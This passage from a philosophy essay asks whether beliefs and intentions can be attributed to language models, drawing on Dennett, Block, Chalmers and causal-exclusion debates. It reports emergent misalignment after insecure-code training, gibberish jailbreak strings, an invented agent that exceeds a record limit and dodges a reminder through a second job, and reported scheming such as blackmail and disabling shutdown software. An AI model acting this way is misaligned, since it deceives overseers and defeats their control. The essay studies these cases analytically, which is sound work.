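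He also works in the opposite order to the researchers in the previous section, who looked for an internal state that meets the conditions for belief. On his view, we first find that we can predict a system's behaviour from the intentional stance, and an internal state then counts as a representation because of its role in regulating that behaviour.

### What the Martian misses

An engineer who understands a thermostat completely gains nothing by attributing beliefs to it. Robert Nozick suggested that cleverer beings might likewise gain nothing by attributing beliefs to us. Martians, for example, might be able to predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. If belief depends on the usefulness of the intentional stance, it seems that we would be believers from our own point of view but not from theirs.

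Dennett answered that such Martians would be missing an objective pattern if they did not see which changes would matter. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. The market would have reacted in much the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if another broker had placed it. Intervening to change how the broker dials would make no difference to the market, but intervening to change what he wants to buy would. The Martians could calculate the result of each change separately and always be right, yet have no description of what the changes that make no difference have in common.

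In another of his examples, a person and a Martian watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate a great many events elsewhere, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away and avoiding a crash. A Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires would be baffled by the person's success.

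*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more precise definition of a pattern, on which data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes, a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". As the exceptions increase, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears.

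His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule determines whether a cell will be on at the next step, based on how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer from about ten trillion of these cells and program it to play chess. A person who knows only the rule can predict the grid perfectly, but must update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she realises that the cells are playing chess, she can instead predict the next move by looking for the best one. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may be a poor player or stray cells may drift in and break the machine.

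The example is good evidence that a description in terms of goals can be objectively correct even when the physics is simple and can be fully described without mentioning goals. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a reader who doubts that a chess program believes anything will doubt it just as much when the program runs on a grid of cells.

Some readers thought Dennett's view reduced beliefs to patterns that cause nothing. He replied with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because fewer passers-by in Tokyo will come to believe that lunch is free. Its colour and lettering matter much less than whether people can understand it. We can discover this by varying the sign and the city, just as we discover other causes. This explanation is causal and mentions beliefs, but it does not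 require each belief to be a separate item in the brain.

Dennett thinks two conflicting interpretations of a person might both predict her well, with no further fact about which describes her real beliefs. Anyone who takes beliefs to be particular states in the brain, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor did, will find this hard to accept. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Their interpretations mostly agree, both predict her behaviour well over many years, and each man treats his failed predictions as noise. But Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Brown was right this time, but Jones may have been right on other occasions when the two disagreed.

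### A machine that looks up every reply

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. By attributing beliefs to the machine, we could predict its replies about as well as we predict a sensible person's. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

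Nobody could build a table that covered every possible conversation. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Dennett makes a related argument that a system's internal complexity tends to grow enormously when it has to handle slightly more situations, so a brain that copes with so many must rely on compact general principles. So when we can predict a real system from the intentional stance across a wide range of situations, we have good evidence that it is not a table.

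The same reasoning applies to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens, so no model can store a reply to each. A model may still have memorised replies to common prompts, so success on unusual prompts is better evidence of something like belief.

Block's machine is impossible to build, but it still counts against the claim that predictability is *all there is* to belief. That claim is about what belief consists in, so it has to be true of imaginary machines too. Block's example is a strong reason to treat predictability as evidence of belief rather than as a definition of it.

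Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view that may avoid the problem. He holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on "superficial" facts about how they behave, how they would behave, and what they consciously experience. The underlying machinery matters only through its effects on these. If behaviour alone counted, he thinks robots and language models might soon have beliefs, or might have them already. The question is harder if conscious experience is also essential. Schwitzgebel could then deny that Block's machine has beliefs by arguing that it experiences nothing, but he would need to know what a language model experiences before attributing beliefs to it.

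### Comparing an agent with a device

Whether or not predictability amounts to belief, we can measure how well the intentional stance predicts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A "device" hypothesis specifies how the system responds to each input. An "agent" hypothesis specifies a goal, and predicts that the system will usually do what best achieves it. They start by giving the two kinds equal probability, then use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does:

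P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the intentional one, "keep the temperature near the setting". By contrast, the Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A device description of this network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that only reacts to its current input.

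Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device hypothesis is a rule for the triangle's next move, based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, so there are about 280 trillion such rules. The agent hypotheses are that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, with some rate of error.

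When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the odds were about 98,000 to 1. The blue balloon was so hard to reach that a triangle without that goal was unlikely to get there even by an inefficient route. When the triangle ran in circles, the evidence overwhelmingly favoured a device.

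These verdicts depend heavily on which hypotheses the researchers include. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed direction towards another. The agent hypotheses did far better than the device hypotheses if they allowed for a change of goal, and far worse if they did not. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither kind of hypothesis predicted its movement well. When the triangle turned at each wall, the device hypotheses did better, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals the method covered.

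An invented example shows how the evidence adds up. A robot makes 10 moves towards a charging point to the east. The hypothesis that it is trying to reach the charger gives each observed move a probability of 0.9. The hypothesis that it has a certain fixed habit gives each one 0.5. The evidence favours the goal by

(0.9 / 0.5)^10 = 1.8^10 ≈ 357 to 1.

If we had started with odds of 100 to 1 against the goal, they would now be about 3.6 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 78%.

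Ten more moves like these would multiply the odds by 357 again, but only against that particular habit. The hypothesis that the robot has a habit of going east also gives each move a probability of 0.9, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and more moves east would favour neither hypothesis. We can distinguish them by moving the charger to the west. The goal hypothesis then gives a westward move a probability of 0.9, while the habit of going east might give it 0.05. One move west would favour the goal by 18 to 1, and two would favour it by 324 to 1. If the robot keeps going east, each move favours the habit by at least 9 to 1.

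Orseau and colleagues did not run this test, since the balloons in their experiments stayed where they were. They also assumed in their agent hypotheses that the triangle had a correct map of the grid, so the experiments tested for goals but not beliefs. To test for a belief, we could move the charger while the robot cannot detect the change. If the robot is acting on a belief about where the charger is, it should go to the old place first. Similarly, we could send the agent with the address records a false message that a colleague has already corrected the last 312. If the agent wants the records to be correct and believes the message, it should stop.

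### Whose beliefs they would be

Even if attributing a belief to a language model predicts its output, it may not be clear what has the belief. The believer might be the network, a character whose words the network produces, or something that exists only for one conversation.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better these models imitate human language, the more likely people are to see the systems built on them as more human than they are. He thought words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. In a later paper, he and two colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can apply everyday psychological words to the character without meaning them literally of the network.

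In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. At the end, the user asks what the object was, then has the chatbot generate that reply again. The second reply may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The character had supposedly been thinking of one object all along, but the network need not have settled on any. Researchers would have to check this in each case, because the rhyming experiments did find an internal state for a word the model had not yet written.

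Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, use a similar idea in *The Persona Selection Model* to explain why human-like descriptions predict models' behaviour so well. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to predict what people with their beliefs and aims would do. Pretraining on vast amounts of such text therefore teaches it to simulate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, even if it is risky to attribute them to the network.

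Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the models did not express such desires. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of person would give that reply to that prompt. Someone who puts security holes in code unasked may well be malicious, but someone who does it on request is just following instructions.

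Researchers had already published these results, so accounting for them is less impressive than predicting them would have been. But there is also evidence from inside GPT-4o, where researchers found a feature that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active after training of this kind. Steering with this feature could make the model's harmful behaviour either more common or less common.

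Dennett argued that the intentional stance works for people because evolution designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. It might work for a language model because of a different cause, which is that the model learned from text written by people who have beliefs. If that is right, the stance can work without the network itself believing anything. But an agent playing the part of a clerk, unlike a character in a novel, changes real records, and we still need the network to explain how.

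Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one view, the network only simulates characters, and all the goals belong to them. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to further them. In one of their experiments, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, one harmless and one that would help to poison a city's water, and says that a coin toss will decide between them. The model then continues the user's message with the result of the toss. It wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it systematically favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the model before its later training usually gave each result about an even chance. Because the model was writing the user's words, it is hard to explain this preference as the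 Assistant choosing what to say.

Chalmers (2026) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. This avoids a difficulty with attributing beliefs to the network. Suppose a company runs two copies of its agent, telling one that the limit is 500 and the other that it is 800. Both copies use the same weights, so if the beliefs belonged to the weights, they would contradict each other. If each conversation has its own beliefs, there is no contradiction. However, the shared weights are also the reason both copies would say that Paris is the capital of France. It may be best to attribute some beliefs to the conversation and others to the weights.

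### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. An agent that stops at record 500, reports the limit when asked, and warns a colleague who is about to exceed it has a quasi-belief that the limit is 500. It may or may not also have a real belief. For Dennett, a rich enough set of quasi-beliefs would simply be beliefs, but Chalmers leaves that open. He says only that the models are *at least* "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

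The term "quasi-belief" lets researchers discuss what a model is likely to do without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. It is less useful for explaining what the model has done. If having a quasi-belief just means behaving in certain ways, then saying that the agent stopped because it had one is rather like saying that sugar dissolved because it is soluble. The explanation does not identify what inside the agent produced the behaviour.

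Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-states are too easy to have. ELIZA, a 1960s program, used simple rules to turn what people typed into questions for them. We could say it had a quasi-desire to know more about the person. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in kind, not in degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or a real one.

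We can address part of this complaint by requiring an interpretation to predict behaviour better than a simple rule does before we credit a system with a quasi-belief. If ELIZA wanted to know about someone's mother, it should stop asking once it had the answer and, if the person changed the subject, look for other ways to find out. It does neither, and the rule "turn the last statement into a question" predicts its behaviour much better. This requirement would rule out attributing curiosity to ELIZA but keep the agent's quasi-belief about the limit, if that quasi-belief continues to guide the agent in new situations. It would not settle whether the agent really believes anything, but the term "quasi-belief" was never meant to.

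### Where the predictions go wrong

The intentional stance is only as good as its predictions, and with language models two things may spoil them.

The beliefs we would attribute to a model change with the prompt. This is not always a problem, because people also change their minds when someone tells them something new. The agent might stay within 500 when its instructions call that limit a rule and exceed it when they call it a suggestion, but a clerk might do the same. It is more worrying if the agent exceeds the limit because someone has swapped two unrelated paragraphs, since the swap gives it no reason to think differently about the limit. The models that answered No to both versions of a question were inconsistent in this way. But the most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study were largely consistent across wordings, so we have to measure how stable apparent beliefs are for each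 model and subject.

The other is that we base our expectations on people, and models can differ from people in ways we would not guess. Language models that were good at mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues report that when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said that it was correct. Certain strings of near-gibberish that no character would find persuasive can make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

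Marks and colleagues reply that in such cases the network is still simulating the Assistant, but badly, as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will give her characters the same mistake. This may well be true of mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". They say that output serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their theory. Without that standard, the theory would be hard to refute, because every human-like output could be counted in its favour and every strange one put down to poor execution. To use the standard, researchers would need a way to recognise such output that does not depend on already knowing what the network is doing.

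Dennett accepts that the intentional stance has limits. He says we should go back to physics when an alarm clock is full of liquid helium. Similarly, someone who wants to predict whether a model will miscount letters should look at how it divides words into tokens, since it does not receive the letters one by one. Treating the model as a careful clerk is a poor way to predict such mistakes, but it may be quite a good way to predict how the same model will answer a rude customer.

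## The argument for leaving beliefs and intentions out

We can predict whether a model will miscount letters better by looking at its tokens than by asking what it believes. Some people think the same is true of everything a model does, and that we should explain all of it without beliefs or intentions.

1. Every output of a language model has a sufficient cause in its weights, its input and the random sampling of tokens.
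2. We can describe those causes completely without mentioning beliefs or intentions.
3. An explanation should not posit states that it does not need.
4. So explanations of a model's outputs should leave beliefs and intentions out.

A cause is sufficient if the effect has to follow from it. Premise 1 is almost literally true. If the engineers had saved the agent's weights, its text and the random numbers used in its sampling, they could rerun the job and it would correct the same 812 records, unless tiny differences in the order of the hardware's arithmetic changed the result.

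The conclusion is only that we should leave out words like "belief" and "intention", the most modest of the three ways of declining to attribute beliefs. The premises give little support to anything bolder. Someone who is sure that models have beliefs can accept premise 1, and premise 2 implies only that we can leave the words out. Premise 3 gives a reason to do so. It may also favour suspending judgement, since we have less reason to believe in states that we don't need in any explanation. To conclude that models have no beliefs, someone would have to add the premise that if models had beliefs, we would need to mention them.

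We can describe a sufficient cause of a model's behaviour without mentioning beliefs. But even the modest conclusion that an explanation doesn't need them follows only if an explanation has to do no more than describe a sufficient cause. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is enough.

### The same argument about people

Suppose one of the clerks stops at record 500. As far as anyone knows, the state of his brain and body, together with what reaches his senses, is also sufficient to cause his movements. A neuroscientist could in principle describe all of this without mentioning beliefs. So if the argument is sound, we should never say that the clerk stopped because he believed the limit was 500. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) criticise a parallel argument that people can't have free will because their brains make them do what they do.

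Most people will take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. Its defenders can accept the result or find a relevant difference between people and models.

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, accepts that people may have no beliefs. He treats our everyday explanations by belief and desire as a theory, with rough laws such as "anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so". He thinks this theory is probably false and that neuroscience will eventually replace it. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run, that it has hardly improved since Sophocles, and that it does not fit together with biology and physics as other sciences do. He adds that people once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but now apply such explanations literally only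 to people and the higher animals.

Churchland rejects beliefs because he thinks the theory that includes them is a bad one, not because neurons are a sufficient cause of what we do. A defender of the numbered argument who wants to accept its conclusion about people therefore has to rely on Churchland's case as well. That case can be challenged. A theory of why people act as they do need not explain sleep, and Churchland calls the belief theory's everyday success at predicting people remarkable. He claims only that the theory is a serious candidate for elimination.

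Critics have objected that Churchland's view that there are no beliefs or intentions refutes itself. They argue that a sentence means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate, so if there are no beliefs or intentions, the sentence "there are no beliefs" is meaningless and can't be true. Churchland replies that this assumes a theory of meaning based on beliefs, which is part of what he rejects. He compares the objection with a defence of "vital spirit", which people in the seventeenth century thought made things alive. A defender might say that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must have none, and so must be dead, and a dead person's words mean nothing. This reply answers the charge of self-refutation, but Churchland still has to explain what makes a sentence meaningful if beliefs do not. He offers only a speculation, in which sentences are like flat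 shadows of much more complex brain states.

Churchland also warns people who define belief by its causes and effects, so that anything with the right pattern of them has beliefs, whatever it is made of. Alchemists once thought a spirit called "mercury" made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemistry made the spirit look unnecessary, an alchemist could have redefined "having the spirit of mercury" as being disposed to shine, to melt when heated and so on. The theory would then have seemed safe from anything chemists discovered. Churchland himself drew the parallel with artificial intelligence, and suspected that copying the outward signs of intelligence might be no better a way to produce it than the alchemists' way of making gold. That is a good reason not to credit a model with a belief merely because it fits a loose description. But some descriptions by causes and effects, such as "valve"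 or "thermostat", are perfectly good, and we can't tell from the alchemy example whether "belief" is one of them.

### Looking for a relevant difference

Anyone who wants to keep attributing beliefs to people must explain why the argument applies only to models. They can't appeal to premise 1, because a parallel claim is true of the clerk.

Those who favour leaving beliefs and intentions out might cite the point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we can guess an animal's drives much better than a model's. We are uncertain about both the model's goal and its belief, and many combinations of the two fit the same action. When the agent went past the 500-record limit, it may have wanted complete records and taken the limit as a suggestion, or it may have wanted to obey and believed the limit was 1,000. There would also be several possible explanations if a clerk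 did this, but we could rule many of them out because we know roughly what clerks want, such as to keep their jobs and go home on time.

Shanahan thinks we should look carefully at how language models work before we use words like "realise" for them, because they are built very differently from people but often behave like them. We can harmlessly say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, since nobody then expects the watch to understand a request. Training makes care more important with language models, because a model that has learned from human text may well write "I thought the limit was only advisory" whether or not anything inside it corresponds to having thought so.

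These are good reasons to require more evidence for attributing a belief to a model than to a clerk. But they depend on how little we know about models, so they will weaken as researchers learn more, while premise 1 will stay just as true. A complete physical cause therefore doesn't make models a special case.

### What the detailed account leaves out

In "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes in it, a square one inch across and a circle one inch in diameter. A rigid cube with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is simple geometry. The cube's side is shorter than an inch, but the diagonal of its face is

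15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches,

which is too long for the circle. A physicist could instead list the position of every atom in the peg and the board, and calculate that no path would take the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either a terrible explanation or not one at all. It buries the two facts that matter, the shape and the rigidity, and it covers only this peg, while the geometry also covers pegs made of steel or ice.

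Fodor (1974) defended the "special sciences", such as psychology and economics, in a similar way. He accepted that everything psychologists study is physical, but denied that their theories must reduce to physics. *Linguistics as a "special science"* (Elffers, 2019) quotes one of his examples, the exchange of money. People can pay with dollar bills, strings of shell beads or a cheque, and no single physical kind covers all of these, so an economist who had to describe each exchange physically could not state Gresham's law.

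These arguments are easy to overstate. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, replies that the atomic account does explain why this peg went through this hole. The atomic account has more depth and the geometric one has more breadth, and which is better depends on what someone wants to know. This seems right, and it means premise 2 may be all we need for some questions. A list of computations may be the best answer if an engineer asks why the agent wrote one particular token. But if she asks why it runs past limits in long jobs for many different customers, she can't learn from the list for one run what the runs have in common.

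*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that some of what models do is easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions than by the details of their implementation. Its main example is a model that introduces a new name for something and uses the name to refer to it. On this account, an attribution is a good explanation if it is much simpler than the alternatives and accurately predicts what would happen in a wide range of other circumstances. The paper treats this as evidence of real beliefs only for people who give some credence to the view that to have beliefs is to be explainable in this way.

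### Whether a belief has anything left to cause

Defenders of the argument can reply that a description in terms of beliefs may be conveniently short and general, but if the physical state was enough to produce the action, the belief was not one of the action's causes.

This reply relies on the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the argument's main principle, that an event can't have more than one sufficient cause. Kim's target was the view that mental states depend on physical ones without being identical to them. On this view, some state of the clerk's nerves was sufficient to stop his hand. If his belief is distinct from that state, it contributed nothing to stopping the hand. Someone who thinks the belief is the physical state, as Davidson did, can avoid this conclusion, but must still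 explain whether the belief's content made any difference.

The principle has some intuitive appeal. Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, takes an example from a Ray Bradbury novel in which a boy gives orders to his town at dawn. Lights come on when he points, and alarm clocks ring when he commands his family to wake. We don't think he caused any of this, because clockwork and other people's habits had already guaranteed it. But the boy's nerves and muscles also guaranteed that his finger would move. If the principle is right, his decision to point was as irrelevant to his finger's movement as it was to the clocks' ringing.

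Yablo answers that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include enough to bring the effect about and nothing the effect did not require. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. The card's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card too, so the proportional cause is the card's being red.

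List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this into a test with two conditions. F makes a difference to G if G is present in all relevantly similar situations with F, and absent in all relevantly similar situations without it. For example, a patient recovers after taking 150 mg of a drug that cures her illness at any dose of 150 mg or more. Taking "at least 150 mg" made the difference, because it meets both conditions. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured her, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would have.

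By this test, the language model's complete state is a poor candidate for the cause of the overrun. That state was sufficient for the overrun, but the agent would almost certainly still have gone past record 500 if one weight had been very slightly different.

List and Menzies apply the test to monkeys whose brain activity Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded while the monkeys reached for targets. Using the firing rates of neurons in a region that encodes plans to reach, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for (guessing would give 12.5%). Many different patterns of individual firings give the same rates. If the exact pattern on one occasion had not occurred, another pattern encoding the same intention probably would have, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, not the exact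 pattern, caused the movement. But the overall firing rates are a third possible cause. They also leave out the details that don't matter, so they might pass the test as well as the intention does, and they are a fact about neurons.

Kim would not have accepted the test, because he held that causes produce their effects rather than merely make a difference to them. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production well enough to support the argument. If production just means being sufficient for an effect under many conditions, too many things count as causes. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but the pill isn't the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

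List and Menzies also accept that the detail sometimes matters. If the pigeon pecked only at crimson, the cause would be the crimson, not the redness. So we have to check for each system whether the more general description identifies the cause. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and questions whether it refutes the exclusion principle even for causes that make a difference. But defenders of the argument can no longer simply assume the principle.

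People seem to look for the same kind of cause when they attribute beliefs. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, showed 41 people animations of a player searching boxes for the keys to a treasure, and had them rank statements about what the player believed. When the player walks to box 1, she may well believe that box 2 is empty, but it is more natural to say that she thinks the key is in box 1. A model that scored each statement by whether the belief made a difference to the player's actions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's rankings, compared with 0.36 for a model that used only the probability that the statement was true. The experiment is about how people talk, so it can't show that the beliefs they cite are real causes, but it suggests that people are already giving a selective kind of causal explanation when they talk about beliefs.

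### One variable and three activations

A belief might predict a model's behaviour when no single activation does, as in this invented example. Engineers give an agent 300 jobs, 100 with instructions in English, 100 in Spanish and 100 in a table of settings. In each format, 50 jobs have a limit of 500 and 50 have no limit. Before each job, the engineers ask the agent what the limit is, and it always answers correctly. It then stops at 500 in 144 of the 150 jobs with a limit and in 6 of the 150 without one, at the same rates in all three formats.

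The engineers find three relevant activations. A is high only when English instructions set the limit, B only when Spanish instructions do, and C only when the table does. Predicting that the agent will stop when A is high and carry on otherwise is correct for 196 jobs, or 65%. Predicting that it will never stop would be correct for 50%. The engineers also attribute to the agent the belief that the limit is 500 whenever it gives that answer. Predictions based on this belief are correct for 288 jobs, or 96%.

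Someone who wants to avoid attributing beliefs can predict just as well from the rule "A or B or C is high". But suppose the engineers add 100 jobs in which any limit appears in a colleague's email, and the agent behaves as before while A, B and C all stay low. Predictions from the rule are now correct for 50 of the new jobs, and predictions from the attributed belief are correct for 96. The engineers could look for a fourth activation to add to the rule, but they would know to add it only because it carried the information that the limit is 500. Yablo quotes W. V. Quine making this point about a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. The cat's brain might be in any of a great many states when it wants this, and Quine doubted that any manageable anatomical description would cover them all.

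Whether A made a difference also depends on how the engineers intervene. If they set A to zero in an English job, the agent loses the information about the limit and exceeds it, so A made a difference. If they remove A but activate B in its place, the agent still stops, so it made no difference that A in particular carried the information. List and Menzies's test is about what happens in similar situations where A is absent, and both situations seem similar enough to the original to count. An engineer should use the first intervention to learn how English instructions affect the agent, and the second to learn why the agent respects limits in every format.

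The example shows only that an explanation covering all the formats needs a variable for what they have in common. That variable might represent what the instructions said, or what the agent accepts for the purposes of the job, rather than a belief. Some models also work differently from this one. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature responded to descriptions in several languages. If the agent had one such feature for the limit, predicting its behaviour from that feature would work as well as predicting it from the belief.

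Smolin and Wilder provide evidence for half of the example. They gave models three kinds of problem: testing for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They presented the same decision as a bet, a probability threshold or a choice between two kinds of error. When they fitted their method to two kinds of problem and two ways of presenting the decision, it still accurately predicted the most capable models' decisions in the third of each. Allowing the method two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve its predictions. They did not look at activations, so a single internal state might have predicted these decisions equally well.

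### Morgan's canon

Premise 3 has a long history in the study of animals. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental capacity if a lower one would explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched Tony push his head through one gap after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then take weeks to learn to do it reliably. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought the dog understood latches.

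Morgan had good evidence in this case because he knew the dog's history. The corresponding evidence about a model would come from its training. If an agent finishes every job it starts, researchers would want to know whether training rewarded finishing.

Morgan did not think the canon could be defended as a preference for simple explanations, because it would often be simplest to suppose that animals think as we do. Likewise, an explanation that attributes only habits to an agent may need hundreds of them to explain what one goal would explain. So premise 3 does not always favour leaving beliefs out, since the result depends on whether we count the kinds of state an explanation posits or the separate assumptions it makes.

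In "Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology" (2005), Sober criticised Morgan's canon, the rule that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological capacity if a lower one would explain it. We can mistakenly attribute a capacity to an animal that lacks it, or deny one to an animal that has it, and the canon guards against only the first mistake. When the evidence fits both explanations, Sober sees no general reason to prefer the lower one, and we may have to say that we don't know.

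The primatologist Frans de Waal used the term "anthropodenial" for the refusal to recognise humanlike traits in animals. He objected to scientists who described apes' kissing as "mouth-to-mouth contact" and their laughter as "vocalized panting", since people and apes are closely related and use these behaviours in similar ways. When closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one mechanism than that each evolved its own. This argument does not apply to language models, which share no ancestor with us. Their outputs resemble ours because training rewarded the resemblance, and quite different mechanisms might produce it. De Waal's more general warning still applies, because describing behaviour in less human terms does not automatically make the description more accurate.

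Some researchers who study whether animals attribute beliefs to one another insist on first rejecting the simpler hypothesis that an animal responds only to how others behave. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) discusses this demand in asking whether language models can attribute beliefs to people. It favours giving a model many different tests and crediting it with the capacity if it passes them, provided we would credit people with it on the same evidence. A simple rule can nearly always account for success on one test, but it becomes less plausible as it must be extended to cover each new kind of test.

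### The cost of each mistake

How much evidence we should demand also depends on what we will do with the answer. Let p be the probability that the agent intended to break the limit. Suppose that acting as if it did, when it did not, would cost F, and that acting as if it did not, when it did, would cost M. Acting as if it did is cheaper on average when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which is the case when

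p > F / (F + M).

Suppose the company is considering extra tests that cost £2,000, and a missed intention would cost it £48,000 in damaged records. It should run the tests if p is above 2,000 / 50,000, or 4%. Now suppose it is deciding whether to tell a customer that the agent deliberately ignored its instructions. If accusing the agent falsely would cost it £45,000 and wrongly staying silent would cost it £5,000, it should make the accusation only if p is above 90%. With p at 20%, the company should run the tests and not make the accusation, and neither decision changes how likely it is that the agent had the intention.

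Some of the harms are harder to measure. If the engineers wrongly say that the agent meant to break the limit, they may overlook their own mistake in stating the limit only once, at the start of a very long text. They may also spend weeks trying to change its motives when repeating the instruction would have been enough. But if the agent did mean to break the limit and they treat the overrun as a lapse, they will add a reminder and expect no more trouble, while the agent may find another way to finish.

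A general ban on attributing beliefs would also make it harder to identify deception, which, as Smolin and Wilder point out, means *knowingly* misleading someone. Engineers could record that a model told a customer something false, but not whether it was mistaken or deceptive. They could make up for some of this loss by reporting more specifically that the false statements stop when the model gets better information, for example, or that they continue until it no longer gains anything by them. But someone who collects enough descriptions of the second kind is close to saying that the model deceives people.

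### What is left of the argument

The argument implies that before attributing an intention to a model, we should state an explanation without one, find a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, and see what the model does. An explanation that cites a mechanism has to pass the same kind of test.

In the case of the address records, repeating the instruction nearly always kept the agent within the limit, as we would expect if the original instruction had lost its influence. An agent determined to finish would have had little reason to heed the reminder, so the engineers can explain the overrun without attributing an intention to break the limit. But suppose that, after the reminder, the agent had stopped at 500, opened a second job and corrected the other 312 records there. The reminder would have restored the instruction's influence, and the agent would have followed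 its wording while avoiding its purpose. The goal of correcting every record would then predict the agent's behaviour better than the instruction's fading influence would, and leaving that goal out would make the engineers' explanation worse. They might still wonder whether to call it an intention or only a quasi-desire.

To justify leaving beliefs and intentions out of every explanation, someone would have to show that cases like the second never arise. That is a claim about what models do, and it does not follow from the fact that their outputs have sufficient causes.

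## Disputed cases of intention in language models

Some researchers say that language models already behave as if they had hidden goals. They define "scheming" as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, and have reported models that lie to a manager, blackmail an employee or disable the software meant to shut them down. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that much of this evidence has the same faults as the studies that once convinced people that apes could learn language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and think the risk is serious enough to justify better experiments.

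### What went wrong in the ape-language studies

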